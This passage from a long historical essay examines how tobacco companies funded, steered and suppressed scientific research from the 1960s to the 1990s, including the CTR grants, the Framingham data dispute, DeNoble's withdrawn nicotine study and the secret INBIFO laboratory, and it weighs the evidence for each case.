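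In November 1979 Homburger went back to the cigarette companies and suggested that his hamsters could help them develop a less harmful product. The next month he quoted British American Tobacco $8.60 per mouse per month for skin-painting tests. SourceWatch found no correspondence between him and the industry after 1980. In 1981 he was running workshops on skin painting for oil company scientists.

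It is hard to say how much of this was punishment. A funder that sincerely distrusted Homburger's machine would also have stopped paying for it, and two funders outside the tobacco industry turned him down as well. But CTR had told the public that the science needed inhalation experiments, and it let go a contractor who could do them just as his results became clearer.

### The American Medical Association's programme

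In 1964 the cigarette companies also began to fund research through the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest professional body of American doctors. They gave $15 million in total to a programme run by the AMA's Education and Research Foundation. Hockett described the arrangement as "somewhat like ours", with a committee that awarded grants to outside scientists. The committee told CTR about its work to avoid duplication, and one scientist served on both boards, but CTR had no responsibility for the research.

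This made the AMA programme more independent of the tobacco companies than CTR was. The companies had created CTR, whereas the AMA had its own members and a reputation to lose.

In its overall conclusion, published in 1978, the committee said it believed most of the research supported the contention that smoking "plays an important role in the development of chronic obstructive pulmonary diseases" (long-term diseases, such as emphysema, that restrict breathing). It also called smoking "a grave danger" to people who already had coronary artery disease.

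The first of these findings went somewhat further than the Surgeon General's committee had in 1964. The committee had called smoking the most important cause of chronic bronchitis in the United States but had not considered its link with emphysema established as causal. By 1978, however, few scientists outside the industry would have been surprised by the AMA's conclusion.

#### The companies' reply

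The House subcommittee wanted to know what the companies thought of the research they had paid for. Horace Kornegay, president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, had testified to Congress in February 1978, before the report came out, but the night before the October hearing he sent a letter declining to appear. Addison Yeaman, who had called TIRC a "public relations gesture" in 1963 and was now CTR's president, also stayed away. Hockett explained that Yeaman was a lawyer and did not feel competent to discuss research.

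That left Hockett to respond on everyone's behalf. He said the research deserved careful consideration and that the AMA committee was "entitled to summarize its impressions". He pointed out that the report was a compilation, not a research study, and that the committee had not judged whether smoking helps cause atherosclerosis, the hardening of the arteries behind most heart disease. He also noted that the committee had said only that the research supported a contention.

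The point about atherosclerosis was fair, because saying that something endangers people with diseased arteries is a narrower claim than saying that it causes the disease. The point about wording was much weaker. Henry Waxman, a congressman from California, asked whether they were being "semantically cute", and they seem to have been.

Hockett accepted that smoking was statistically associated with lung cancer, bronchitis and emphysema, but would not say that it caused any of them. When Waxman asked whether smokers become dependent on cigarettes, Hockett replied that he depended on stewed apricots "pretty strongly". Waxman called him the industry's "flak-catcher" and gave up. Representatives of the AMA, including the chairman of its trustees, Robert Hunter, testified the next day.

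Nobody seems to have stopped the AMA's grantees from publishing. Hockett said that nearly all of their papers had appeared in journals before 1975. The committee gave its verdict at least three years after most of the evidence for it had appeared, and about fourteen years after the programme began. Throughout that time, the companies could truthfully say that doctors were still studying the question with the industry's money.

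### Special Projects and the Framingham Heart Study

Special Projects bypassed CTR's scientific board. According to the US Department of Justice, lawyers recommended which projects to approve, the companies accepted the recommendations, and lawyers then administered the work and reported on it to the Committee of Counsel, a group of the industry's lawyers. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Kessler (2006) discussed Special Projects in the part of her judgment on joint research directed by executives and lawyers, next to a part on "witness development".

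Such research was useful to lawyers because a company sued by sick smokers needs experts who can tell a jury that something else may have caused the illness. The company is entitled to pay those experts. But these projects carried the name of CTR, a fund that advertised its scientific independence, and a reader who saw that name on a paper would probably assume that CTR's scientific board had chosen the work.

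Wolinsky counted at least nine CTR-funded researchers who presented statements at House hearings on cigarette labels in 1983, though some may not have held Special Projects. In a comment published with his article, the physician Alan Blum added that the Tobacco Institute's newspaper covered the views of CTR's grantees at length but rarely mentioned who had paid them.

Special Projects supported scientists including Carl Seltzer, a researcher affiliated with Harvard's Peabody Museum. Citing documents from a court case, Gammill reports in *Harvard Got Funds From Tobacco Council 'Special Projects' Unit* that Seltzer received up to $70,000 a year. James Glenn, CTR's chairman, said the money was for anthropological work. In a memo from the same case, Brown & Williamson's general counsel described the Special Projects division as run by company lawyers who wanted to fund scholars able to cast doubt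 on the link between smoking and disease.

The totals are in dispute. The Boston Globe put Harvard's Special Projects money at $4.8 million, while Glenn said CTR's files showed less than $500,000 between 1972 and 1980. The Globe may have counted money from other industry accounts. The Department of Justice alleges that companies often paid the same scientist through several sources, and Kessler's judgment lists grants to institutions under the lawyers' own special accounts. Harvard officials said they could not use the university's archives to trace how the money was spent.

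#### Who paid for Framingham

The Framingham Heart Study, one of the most respected studies of its kind, had followed more than 5,000 men and women in a Massachusetts town to find out what leads to heart disease. It ran short of money at a time that suited the tobacco companies. In 1970 the AMA ended its support and a committee of the National Heart Institute recommended stopping the clinical examinations, according to UCSF's *Tobacco industry funding delayed data on heart study*. Thomas Dawber, the study's former director, raised $500,000 from private sources to keep it going, according to his obituary in The Independent.

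CTR offered money for analyses related to smoking. In *A delicate diplomatic situation*, Cataldo, Bero and Malone (2010) conclude from industry documents that CTR wanted full access to the data so that Seltzer could reanalyse them. He was to suggest that most of the illness and death blamed on tobacco came from "constitutional" factors, meaning personal characteristics such as age or ethnicity.

Once CTR had the data, it stopped funding Framingham's principal investigator, who disagreed with Seltzer. Seltzer then published critiques of the Framingham team's later papers.

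He had formed his opinion without Framingham's data. In 1968 The Harvard Crimson reported his argument that the evidence did not establish smoking as a cause of coronary heart disease. He may already have been receiving industry money by then. SourceWatch's *Carl C. Seltzer* puts his career earnings from tobacco sources at more than $2 million, though this page is as partisan as the one on Homburger. Either way, CTR could give the data to someone whose conclusion it could predict. This is an unusually clear case of selection by the funder, and Seltzer may have believed everything he wrote.

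#### Whether the money delayed the findings

UCSF's claim that tobacco money delayed the findings that identified smoking as a major risk factor for heart disease seems too strong. In 1964, Doyle and colleagues reported that smokers had heart attacks at more than twice the rate of non-smokers, based on ten years of observation that included 2,282 Framingham men. Large tables of the Framingham study's measurements became freely available to outside researchers in 1968, according to NIH's *Framingham Heart Study* (2025). Anyone who wanted to test the link between smoking and heart disease could have started before CTR paid for anything.

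The government later resumed funding the study, which began enrolling a second generation of participants in 1971.

In their summary, Cataldo and colleagues make the more modest and more plausible claim that Seltzer's critiques confused people about heart disease and smoking. A doctor reading a journal in the 1970s would have found the Framingham team and a Harvard-affiliated scientist reaching different conclusions from data on the same participants. Few readers would have known why CTR had wanted Seltzer to have the data.

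The principal investigator had accepted money to help keep smoking analyses going and ended up with a well-equipped critic. CTR might not have offered the money on condition that the Framingham team control any reanalysis. But refusing outsiders access to data is bad scientific practice, whoever asks. Reanalyzing the data was not wrong in itself, so the objection to CTR's conduct has to rest on its hidden purpose and on its dropping the scientist who disagreed.

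### Ernst Wynder and Philip Morris

Ernst Wynder helped establish the link between smoking and lung cancer in 1950 and produced tumours on mice in 1953, both without tobacco money. Philip Morris approached him afterwards.

In 1955 Andrew O'Keeffe contacted Wynder on behalf of Philip Morris, which planned to repeat the mouse experiments and wanted his advice. O'Keeffe reported that Wynder kept presenting himself as "pro-improved tobacco" rather than as an opponent of tobacco. Others at the company thought he mainly wanted publicity.

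Philip Morris's first donations went to Wynder's employer, the Sloan Kettering institute, which received $25,000 a year for three years from 1961. In the autumn of 1962 the institute's director, Frank Horsfall, and other officials began to screen Wynder more strictly before letting him speak on its behalf. An internal Philip Morris memo from 1964 said that this had had a "proper and pleasing effect" and recommended further donations.

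The memo's author had a reason to persuade colleagues that the money was working. Horsfall also publicly doubted that smoking caused cancer, so he might have restrained Wynder without any donation. Still, the episode suggests that a company unhappy with one scientist's results may do better to fund the scientist's superiors.

Wynder left to found the American Health Foundation, which was to study prevention and help develop a less harmful cigarette. By 1969 he was asking the industry for unrestricted support and, according to a Philip Morris memo, calling himself one of its best friends. Philip Morris lent him a smoking machine and later offered $30,000 as a blanket fee for consulting his staff. In 1974 the company agreed to pay for a project to test less harmful cigarettes, which was expected to cost $430,000 over about three years. Between 1973 and 1995 it gave his foundation at least $5.7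 million.

#### What changed in the work

Wynder's basic conclusion about cigarettes did not change. In 1964 he said it was "quite unrealistic" to think smoking could ever be safe, and in 1988 he was still urging manufacturers to reduce tar because some people would go on smoking. He had been interested in safer cigarettes since the 1950s, before his foundation depended on anyone for money.

Wynder did start giving more attention to diet as a factor in cancer. The subject was legitimate, and Philip Morris had not created his interest in it, but the company had a good reason to pay for the work. One of its employees wrote that Wynder and Gio Gori, the National Cancer Institute official who had turned Homburger away, were "taking off some of the heat".

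Philip Morris's influence is easiest to see in the foundation's publicity. The foundation's public relations agency, Ruder & Finn, also worked for the company. When the foundation opened a new building, the agency prepared the press kit and told the company that it contained "not one single mention of the problem of smoking and health". Wynder may not have known about the message, but he would almost certainly have noticed the omission if he read the press kit.

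Wynder regularly thanked the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute in his papers, but researchers who later searched his publications found no acknowledgement of Philip Morris's funding.

In 1987, Wynder and two colleagues published a paper on dietary fat and lung cancer. A senior Philip Morris executive wrote that the original work had come from a company employee, Jet Lincoln. He said the company had given it to Wynder "as we have no credibility", and that Wynder had confirmed it, rewritten it and published it. The paper did not mention this. Philip Morris was unhappy with Wynder's changes, so he had evidently done more than sign what the company sent him. But readers judging whether diet might explain part of the link between smoking and lung cancer needed to know that a cigarette maker had started the work.

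Wynder doubted for years that secondhand smoke caused lung cancer, and Philip Morris promoted his doubts. These doubts were consistent with his data, and Richard Doll, who took a much harder line on active smoking, also thought in 1986 that the effect was generally small. In 1993 scientists at Wynder's foundation found that non-smokers exposed to smoke absorb a substance that causes lung cancer. Wynder accepted the evidence, and Philip Morris's support began to shrink around the same time.

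In 1997, near the end of his life, Wynder wrote that scientists who took tobacco money "were muted", without saying whether he included himself.

### How the cases compare

Researchers published these results in journals despite taking the companies' money. Homburger published his even though his contract gave CTR a claim to them. The AMA's grantees published theirs as they went along, and the 1993 study of secondhand smoke came from a foundation that Philip Morris had supported for twenty years.

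Delay is harder to show. The AMA committee took years to draw a conclusion from papers already in print, but committees are often slow, and there is no sign that the companies asked it to wait. The evidence of softening is better, although the clearest example, Wynder's press kit, concerns what journalists heard rather than what his scientists wrote.

The cases are most alike in what happened to the scientists' funding. CTR stopped funding Homburger after the dispute over his hamsters, and the Framingham investigator after he disagreed with Seltzer. Philip Morris cut back its support for Wynder's foundation at about the time he changed his mind about secondhand smoke. Each decision might have had an innocent explanation, and the timing of the Wynder cut is only approximate, but it would be a considerable coincidence if all three decisions were innocent.

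These scientists were also unusual. By 1978, CTR had approved projects by hundreds of others, and Friedman's uneventful experience may be closer to the norm than Homburger's. Most grantees said they were not studying the link between smoking and health, so they would have had no bad news about cigarettes to give CTR.

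## 1967 to 1994: company laboratories closed after unwelcome findings

Homburger lost his funding, but he kept his laboratory and published his results in journals. Scientists employed by a cigarette company had much less freedom. The company owned their animals and notebooks, decided which papers they could publish, and could close their laboratory without warning, as R.J. Reynolds did in 1970 and Philip Morris did in 1984.

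### The Mouse House

In 1967 Joseph Bumgarner joined the biological research division of R.J. Reynolds in Winston-Salem, North Carolina. He worked in a laboratory known as the Mouse House, on a project to find out whether smoking caused emphysema and, if so, which parts of the smoke were responsible. The researchers made mice, rats and rabbits inhale smoke through tubes in their noses or throats.

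In March 1970 Reynolds ordered Bumgarner and 25 colleagues to hand their notebooks to its legal department, then fired them. Bumgarner described this in a 1996 deposition for the state of Texas, which was suing the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Says Reynolds Feared Test Results* (1996) reports his testimony that supervisors had praised the work and that the staff heard only that the company was changing direction. He read aloud from an internal document that recorded "a diffuse, marked emphysema throughout the lungs" of one test animal. He strongly suspected that Reynolds had fired them because a court could subpoena anything they produced.

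Reynolds gave a different explanation. Its lawyer, Theodore Grossman, said most of the division's work had served the company's non-tobacco businesses, and that Reynolds needed it less after selling a subsidiary and dropping a planned acquisition. He added that the emphysema work had produced no major breakthrough and that other researchers were doing similar studies.

A memo from a rival company contains evidence for both sides. In December 1969 L. Weissbecker of Philip Morris met a Dr Price of Reynolds at a CTR meeting and wrote down what he learned. Bergman and Zill reproduce the memo in *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*. Price said that Reynolds had exposed rats to the smoke of up to 500 cigarettes and that the rats had developed emphysema. He also said that the company combined its nicotine work with tests of whether packaging was toxic, which supports Grossman's point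 about the other businesses. But Reynolds had recently hired someone to study lung cells, which a company planning to close the laboratory would not usually do.

Grossman's remark about the lack of a breakthrough is harder to accept. In 1964 the Surgeon General's committee had declined to call smoking an established cause of emphysema, so outside scientists would have wanted to see animals that developed the disease after breathing smoke. Weissbecker's memo went to Helmut Wakeham and Thomas Osdene, two senior research managers at Philip Morris, so they knew about the result three months before Reynolds dismissed the people who had produced it.

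### Lawyers and the research files at Reynolds

Reynolds's lawyers had taken an interest in the research files before the closure. In 1969 Murray Senkus, the research director, wrote to Max Crohn of the legal department that he foresaw no difficulty in removing certain reports if defending lawsuits required it. The Los Angeles Times' *1969 Reynolds Memo Urges Removing Files* (1998) reports that the memo also discussed declaring findings "invalidated". When Minnesota's lawyers showed the memo to a jury, the Minnesota Daily noted that nothing presented that day suggested anyone had removed a report.

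More evidence soon came from the company's own side. In 1985 Jones, Day, Reavis & Pogue, the main outside law firm for Reynolds, had studied company papers and interviewed current and former employees. Its 104-page memo became public in 1998, after the courts rejected the companies' claim that such documents were confidential. The Los Angeles Times' *RJR Lawyers Quashed Research, Memo Says* reports that the memo cites a handwritten note by Alan Rodgman, the chemist who had called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming". Rodgman wrote that he had "destroyed reports and letters for legal reasons". He may have meant only a few papers, but he was describing something he had already done, whereas Senkus had only made an offer.

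The law firm found that Reynolds generally did not allow research on smoking and health in its own laboratories, and that lawyers chose the outside projects. G. Robert Di Marco, who became research director in 1982, recalled that "it was understood that the lawyers controlled things in this area". One lawyer told the scientists to write "alleged" every time they mentioned carcinogens.

Some of the research that the lawyers held back could have helped smokers. In the mid-1970s a company scientist named John Reynolds found a way to remove carbon monoxide from cigarette smoke, but the lawyers would not let him publish it. He later said he believed they feared the company would then have to adopt a safer but potentially very expensive process. Company scientists had apparently met similar resistance in the mid-1960s over a way to filter out nitrosamines, which are also hazardous.

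Charles Blixt, the company's general counsel, replied that lawyers would naturally be interested in such matters when hundreds of other lawyers were suing the industry. That justifies lawyers reading research reports, but not preventing publication of a method for removing carbon monoxide. The memo relies on employees' memories, and some of those employees may have resented the lawyers. But the law firm wrote it to help defend Reynolds and had no motive to make its client look worse.

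### The alleged agreement between companies

In its 2003 filing the US Department of Justice alleged that the cigarette makers had a "Gentlemen's Agreement" under which no company would do biological research on smoking in its own laboratories or compete by claiming that its cigarettes were healthier. Each company would have benefited, because if one of them showed that smoke caused emphysema in rats, smokers suing the others could use the result too.

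The best evidence for some such agreement is a 1968 memo in which Wakeham urged Philip Morris to start biological research. He wrote that some of the major companies seemed to be expanding such work "in spite of previous arrangements within the tobacco industry". SourceWatch's *Need for Biological Research by Philip Morris Research and Development* takes this as a reference to the agreement but still calls the agreement rumoured.

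Wakeham was writing to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the arrangements. But he mentioned them because companies were ignoring them, and Reynolds's Mouse House operated for about three years. His memo doesn't show that rivals pressed Reynolds to close it, and the company's fear of lawsuits would explain the closure without any agreement.

### A nicotine substitute that would spare the heart

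Victor DeNoble was a psychologist who studied how drugs affect the brains and behaviour of animals. In the winter of 1979 William Dunn, who managed behavioural research at Philip Morris, called to offer him a job. Salon's *Civil warrior* (2000) reports that Dunn already knew about experiments DeNoble had not finished. DeNoble was flattered at the time but later found this strange.

*Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, DeNoble's sworn evidence in the government's racketeering case about twenty years later, gives the fullest account of what followed. The government did not pay him, and he testified as a fact witness, not an expert. But he had an interest in the story, because he made his living lecturing on drugs and the brain to hundreds of thousands of schoolchildren a year. His memory for dates and figures is sometimes imprecise, but company documents support much of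 what he said.

DeNoble arrived in Richmond, Virginia, in April 1980 to set up a laboratory for a Philip Morris project that was already running. Nicotine makes the heart beat faster and narrows the blood vessels, which raises blood pressure. Philip Morris wanted a molecule that would have nicotine's rewarding effect on the brain without straining the heart in this way. The company could then replace the nicotine in tobacco with the substitute. DeNoble accepted the job because he thought a tobacco company was asking him to make its product safer.

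Chemists in another department altered the nicotine molecule slightly and sent the new compounds to DeNoble in vials. He estimated that he had tested several hundred. Leo Abood, a consultant at the University of Rochester, screened promising ones on strips of guinea pig intestine, whose contractions helped predict effects on the heart. Compounds that passed went back to Richmond for behavioural tests. Only one, 2'-methylnicotine, remained a serious candidate. DeNoble recalled that rats pressed a lever for it as they did for nicotine, although he could not find the result in his old reports.

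A cigarette containing this substance would still have produced tar, so at best it would have been less dangerous to the heart. But the project made sense only if people smoked mainly for nicotine's effect on the brain. DeNoble said he never heard anyone at Philip Morris seriously question that assumption.

### What the rats did

DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele needed a good measure of how rewarding nicotine was before they could judge a substitute. They used self-administration, a method James Weeks had invented in 1962. They ran a tube from a pump into a rat's vein and put the rat in a chamber with two levers, only one of which sent a dose of nicotine into its blood. A drug counts as a reinforcer if the rat presses the working lever more often and keeps doing so.

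Other scientists had already published at least three papers on rats and nicotine using this method, but they had used food to encourage the animals, so it was hard to tell whether the rats wanted the nicotine or had connected it with being fed. DeNoble's group got rats to press the lever for nicotine alone by delivering each dose in 3 to 4 seconds instead of 11 to 13. When the researchers made each dose smaller, the rats pressed more often.

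The study used 18 rats, though not all of them went through every stage. This was a large number for this kind of work, because the researchers compared each rat with itself under different conditions, in some cases over six months to a year.

The researchers then tested whether the reward came from nicotine's effects in the brain or on nerves elsewhere in the body. Rats given mecamylamine, a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, did not self-administer nicotine. Rats given hexamethonium, which blocks nicotine's effects only outside the brain, kept pressing the lever. This suggested that the reward came from nicotine's effects in the brain.

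DeNoble concluded that nicotine was a weak reinforcer in rats and that it acted through the brain. "Weak" meant that rats would not work as hard for it as for cocaine or amphetamine. Alcohol is also a weak reinforcer in rats, so weak reinforcement in rats is a poor predictor of how people will respond.

Later retellings often go further. In 1994 the Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, reported that Philip Morris researchers had concluded, as the Surgeon General had, that nicotine was addictive. DeNoble testified that the study was not meant to test this, and that self-administration is one hallmark of a drug with potential for abuse but does not by itself prove addiction. He had explained the distinction to his managers in memos at the time. According to Salon, Dunn hired him to examine an addictive drug, but in the testimony his task was to help replace it.

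#### Acetaldehyde

In late 1981 the laboratory began to test acetaldehyde, a chemical almost as plentiful in cigarette smoke as nicotine. Rats pressed a lever to get it, as they had for nicotine. Small doses of the two together had a stronger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and a combination could be rewarding even when neither dose was rewarding alone.

Philip Morris was pleased with this work. Executives who heard about it in January 1982 discussed using the best ratio of the two chemicals in a product for South America. A colleague, Frank Ryan, found that the amounts of nicotine and acetaldehyde in existing brands predicted their sales. DeNoble remembered the accuracy as above 80%, while notes of the meeting give 96%. Either figure is weak evidence about what smokers crave, since brands also differ in price, taste and advertising. DeNoble thought Ryan's finding gave the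 laboratory work only "anecdotal credibility". DeNoble did not know whether the company ever used the findings in a cigarette.

### From permission to closure

The company had been secretive about the laboratory from the beginning. For about two years DeNoble could not discuss the work at research meetings, and the rats arrived at night or very early in the morning. In March 1980, just before DeNoble started, Dunn had summarised the position that the company's lawyers took against the families of dead smokers. It included the claim that "within our laboratories no work is being conducted on biological systems", which the presence of rats made hard to defend.

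DeNoble's superiors also asked him to write a review of public statements that nicotine was addictive, as an academic outsider would. They wanted material for a public reply that used nothing the company had learned in Richmond.

In late 1982 DeNoble presented his work at the company's headquarters in New York. He remembered a single question, from senior executive Ross Millhiser, who asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". Early the next year several lawyers arrived at the laboratory and spent about six months reviewing and copying all its documents. Osdene and Jim Charles, DeNoble's manager, told the staff that the industry faced a threat of litigation.

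DeNoble had meanwhile written up the lever experiment and asked for permission to publish. The paper went through his managers, the research director and, he thought, the legal department in New York. In January 1983 the company allowed him to submit it to the journal *Psychopharmacology* and present the work at a meeting of the American Psychological Association. The journal's reviewers accepted it in September.

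In July, Charles and Osdene told DeNoble to withdraw the paper, and the company also stopped the presentation. The results had not changed since January, but the lawyers had spent most of that time reading them. DeNoble could not remember the exact reason he was given, but he thought Charles had said that the work was sensitive and that the New York office was worried about the timing. Herbert Barry, the journal's editor, later confirmed that the company had forced the withdrawal, and told the Deseret News that it was highly unusual for an author to withdraw an accepted paper.

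By September the company was considering ways to continue the acetaldehyde work elsewhere. It might move the researchers to its Swiss laboratory, set them up at a university, or fire them and rehire them as independent contractors. Charles and Osdene explained that Philip Morris did not want anyone to misinterpret the work if news of it got out.

In November Shep Pollack, who DeNoble thought was then president of Philip Morris USA, and a company lawyer, Fred Newman, came to watch the rats. Pollack asked whether the demonstration meant nicotine was addictive, and Newman told DeNoble not to answer. Newman asked whether a government agency would use the same test, and DeNoble said the National Institute on Drug Abuse used exactly this procedure. Newman said, "Dammit, you've made us into a pharmaceutical company!" and hurried Pollack out. Newman presumably feared that regulators would treat cigarettes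 as they treat drugs.

In January 1984 managers told DeNoble to expand the laboratory. On 5 April Charles called him in, praised the work and said the company was ending animal research immediately. DeNoble was to switch off the equipment, stop the experiments in progress and kill the rats. He was told this was because the research was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. When he returned the following week to open a safe, the equipment, cages and data were gone.

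The company treated him less harshly than Reynolds had treated the Mouse House staff. He could take a much lower post, leave with a cash settlement, or stay on the payroll while he looked for another job. He chose the last option and found a job within a week or two.

Because Philip Morris dropped work that was making progress, DeNoble concluded that it had never been committed to a product safer for the heart. The evidence is mixed. The company had spent years on the substitute, and the laboratory had trouble getting enough of the compounds to test. Gladys Kessler, the judge in the racketeering case, ruled that the companies had "suppressed research". But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, she also found that the government had not proved that they deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes.

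### The lifelong confidentiality agreement

When DeNoble joined Philip Morris, he signed an agreement to keep his research confidential unless the company expressly allowed him to disclose it. The agreement had no end date, so it still applied after he left. In March 1985 he asked Osdene for permission to submit the unpublished work to journals, and in May Osdene refused.

In early 1986 DeNoble and Mele sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology* without permission. One was the lever study. The other described where in the brain nicotine acts to cause the collapse that Abood had discovered in injected rats. In April they also presented separate work at a scientific meeting in St. Louis on how rats become less sensitive to nicotine with repeated doses.

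Eric Taussig, a company lawyer, wrote to DeNoble on 23 April that DeNoble had broken his agreement. DeNoble and Mele spoke at another meeting in August, and on 10 September Taussig wrote that any further breach would "result in action being taken". DeNoble telephoned to warn him that two papers were already on their way to publication. He described Taussig's response as "anger, and lots of it", and his own as fear. It was too late to stop the paper on the brain, which had gone to press, but DeNoble withdrew the lever study for the second time. No journal had published it by the time he testified.

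Companies have legitimate reasons for agreements like this one. DeNoble accepted that drug makers routinely delay publication while they apply for patents. He thought his case was different because the lever study revealed nothing about a product and Philip Morris was withholding it only because the company disliked the result. Henry Waxman, the congressman who later released the study, agreed that Philip Morris owned the research and probably had no legal duty to publish it, but he thought the company had a moral duty to do so.

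A promise that expired after five years would have protected a new product and still let the findings out while they were useful. A lifelong one allowed the company to decide separately about each result, for good. Its decisions were not random:

| Finding | What Philip Morris did |
|---|---|
| Nicotine injected into a rat's brain makes it collapse | Allowed a general paper in 1981 |
| The part of the brain responsible | Refused permission; the authors published it in 1986 anyway |
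| Rats press a lever for nicotine, because of its effect on the brain | Gave permission in January 1983 and took it back in July |
| Rats become tolerant to nicotine | Refused permission; the authors presented it in 1986 and received a legal warning |
| Rats behave normally after nicotine is taken away | Encouraged publication |
| Acetaldehyde strengthens nicotine's effect | Kept it confidential, under the code name E-44 |

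The company liked the finding that rats given nicotine regularly carried on with their usual tasks when the nicotine was suddenly stopped. In a memo recommending DeNoble for promotion, Charles called this result "most important for PM and the industry", because it suggested that nicotine did not cause physical dependence. DeNoble said this was the only study the company encouraged him to publish.

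The result was probably sound, and other research on rats agreed with it. But somebody who read it without the lever study or the tolerance study would have been misled about what the laboratory had found.

### What became public in 1994

Investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contacted DeNoble in about February 1994, and he told them he was bound by a secrecy agreement. In March he met Waxman's staff, and on 31 March Waxman released the lever study. In early April DeNoble met David Kessler, the head of the FDA. On 14 April the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that nicotine was not addictive, and on 28 April DeNoble testified before Waxman's subcommittee.

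Philip Morris denied suppressing anything. In a statement reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says*, the company said that DeNoble had published dozens of papers, five of them based on his nicotine research there, and that it had never sought an injunction against him. It said it knew of one occasion when he had skipped its review process, and that it had told him not to publish until he completed it.

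Each of these points may be true. The five papers show that the company allowed some nicotine research into print, although they might include the brain paper he published without its permission. The company didn't need an injunction because a lawyer's letter had been enough. The remark about the review process fits what happened in 1986 but not in 1983, when Philip Morris withdrew the lever study even though it had passed the company's review.

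#### How much science lost

Experts disagree about how much the suppression mattered. Jack Henningfield, a senior scientist at the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told the Deseret News that it had "set the field back six years at least", until Canadian researchers did similar work. He knew DeNoble from their time in Minnesota and had seen a draft before the first withdrawal, so he was well informed but not a detached judge.

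The defence called Peter Rowell, a pharmacologist at the University of Louisville who had earned about $175,000 from tobacco litigation by the end of 2004. In *Joint Defendants' Written Direct Examination of Peter P. Rowell, Ph.D*, he agreed with DeNoble's description of the results but said that scientists already knew them and that only the improved method was new.

Rowell is probably right that no single result would have astonished specialists in 1983. But a better method can be valuable when earlier experiments had mixed up the effects of nicotine and food, and he did not discuss the comparison of mecamylamine with hexamethonium. The Surgeon General still declared nicotine addictive in 1988 without the lever study. The suppression seems to have delayed one line of research by some years, and it deprived the public of a chance to learn that a cigarette maker's own laboratory had produced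 evidence that nicotine was addictive while the industry was denying it.

### INBIFO

Philip Morris had owned a laboratory in Germany for more than a decade by the time it ended animal research in Richmond. *Leading tobacco manufacturer conceals links to tobacco research facility* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2004) announced that Martin McKee, Pascal Diethelm and Jean-Charles Rielle had investigated the German laboratory using industry documents.

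Wakeham had first proposed an American laboratory. In 1969 he argued that Philip Morris needed to know more about its products than anyone else, so that outsiders' findings could not surprise it. Joseph Cullman, the chairman, had "serious reservations" but was willing to pay for research in Europe, which he considered "relatively lacking in risk". INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne, came up for sale in 1970. Wakeham recommended buying it because it was a place to do "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country".

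#### How the company hid its ownership

Philip Morris bought INBIFO through a Swiss subsidiary. It then appointed Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish professor, as an intermediary between the laboratory and the American headquarters. The company decided which studies INBIFO would do. Rylander summarised the reports and sent them to the United States, and the Swiss subsidiary paid him as its consultant. Cigarette samples also went through Switzerland.

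In 1977 a Swiss researcher suggested posting samples directly to INBIFO in Cologne. Robert Seligman, a senior executive, objected that the company had "gone to great pains to eliminate any written contact with INBIFO", and asked for every copy of the suggestion back. If the samples could not go through Switzerland, he proposed using a dummy address in Cologne. Osdene was Rylander's contact in Richmond and later ordered DeNoble to withdraw his paper. In a handwritten note, Osdene asked people to send important documents to his home, where he would "act on them & destroy".

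Many employees knew nothing about this. Ian Uydess, a scientist who worked with Osdene, said in 1996 that Philip Morris seemed to have an "inner company" for research on smoking and health.

#### What INBIFO found about sidestream smoke

Sidestream smoke rises from the burning end of a cigarette between puffs, while mainstream smoke is what the smoker draws through the cigarette. Most of the secondhand smoke in a room is sidestream smoke, so the company had good reason to want to know which was more toxic.

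In 1982 INBIFO reported on experiments in which rats breathed either mainstream or sidestream smoke for 21 days. All the rats were exhausted at the end of each day. Those exposed to mainstream smoke had recovered by the next morning, but the sidestream group still had shaggy fur and made whistling and rattling sounds as they breathed. They also had worse damage to the lining of the nose, including dead tissue. It would have taken two to four times the dose of mainstream smoke to match the effects of sidestream smoke on weight, appetite, temperature and breathing. Rylander wrote to Osdene that nobody had ever seen such extensive hardening of the tissue.

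These results do not show how dangerous it is to live with a smoker, because the rats breathed concentrated smoke for three weeks, while people usually breathe it diluted over many years. But outside researchers were beginning to study whether secondhand smoke caused lung cancer, and it would have helped them to know that secondhand smoke came from the part of the smoke that was more toxic dose for dose.

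#### What stayed unpublished

McKee and his colleagues traced more than 800 INBIFO reports on sidestream smoke from 1981 to 1989, though some were probably parts of the same study. The laboratory's scientists do not appear to have published a paper on sidestream smoke until 1994, and McKee's team found no sign that the 1982 results ever appeared in a journal.

The scientists did publish on other subjects. One paper linked lung cancer to drinking green tea. Others questioned the chemical tests for measuring people's exposure to smoke, or found that common cigarette additives were not toxic. McKee told the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine that what the scientists published "appears to differ considerably from what was not". The investigators were not neutral. Rylander had sued Diethelm and Rielle for libel over their statements about his links with the industry, and McKee had been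 a witness in the case. A Geneva court found in December 2003 that the statements were true.

Philip Morris also worried about who might read INBIFO's files, and in 1990 it asked the law firm Shook, Hardy and Bacon whether American courts could demand them. The lawyers said they could. The files were then reviewed for anything on secondhand smoke. The laboratory also began publishing more often on tobacco. Tobacco, cigarettes, nicotine or lung cancer appeared in the titles of eight of its 53 papers from 1972 to 1989, and 48 of its 76 papers from 1990 to 1998.

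The investigators suggest the lawyers' advice explains the change, because the company could no longer count on keeping the work secret. The spread of smoking bans also gave Philip Morris a reason to want published research on the subject. In 1997 one of its executives, Richard Carchman, asked two colleagues to help ensure that INBIFO's completed studies of secondhand smoke were submitted to journals. He called publishing some of them "of critical importance" but did not explain why.

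## 1981 to 2026: secondhand smoke research, and how far funding shifts findings

By the 1990s, when INBIFO's scientists began to publish on secondhand smoke, governments were already citing other research to justify banning smoking indoors. The companies could answer earlier findings by saying that adults who smoked were free to take a risk, but an office clerk who breathed a colleague's smoke had not chosen that risk. A workplace ban also leaves smokers fewer hours to smoke, so it can reduce sales even if nobody quits. Bero dates this threat to the industry to the 1970s in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*.

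In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, told the Tobacco Institute that the long-run answer was to develop and publicise "clear-cut, credible, medical evidence that passive smoking is not harmful", which specified the result in advance.

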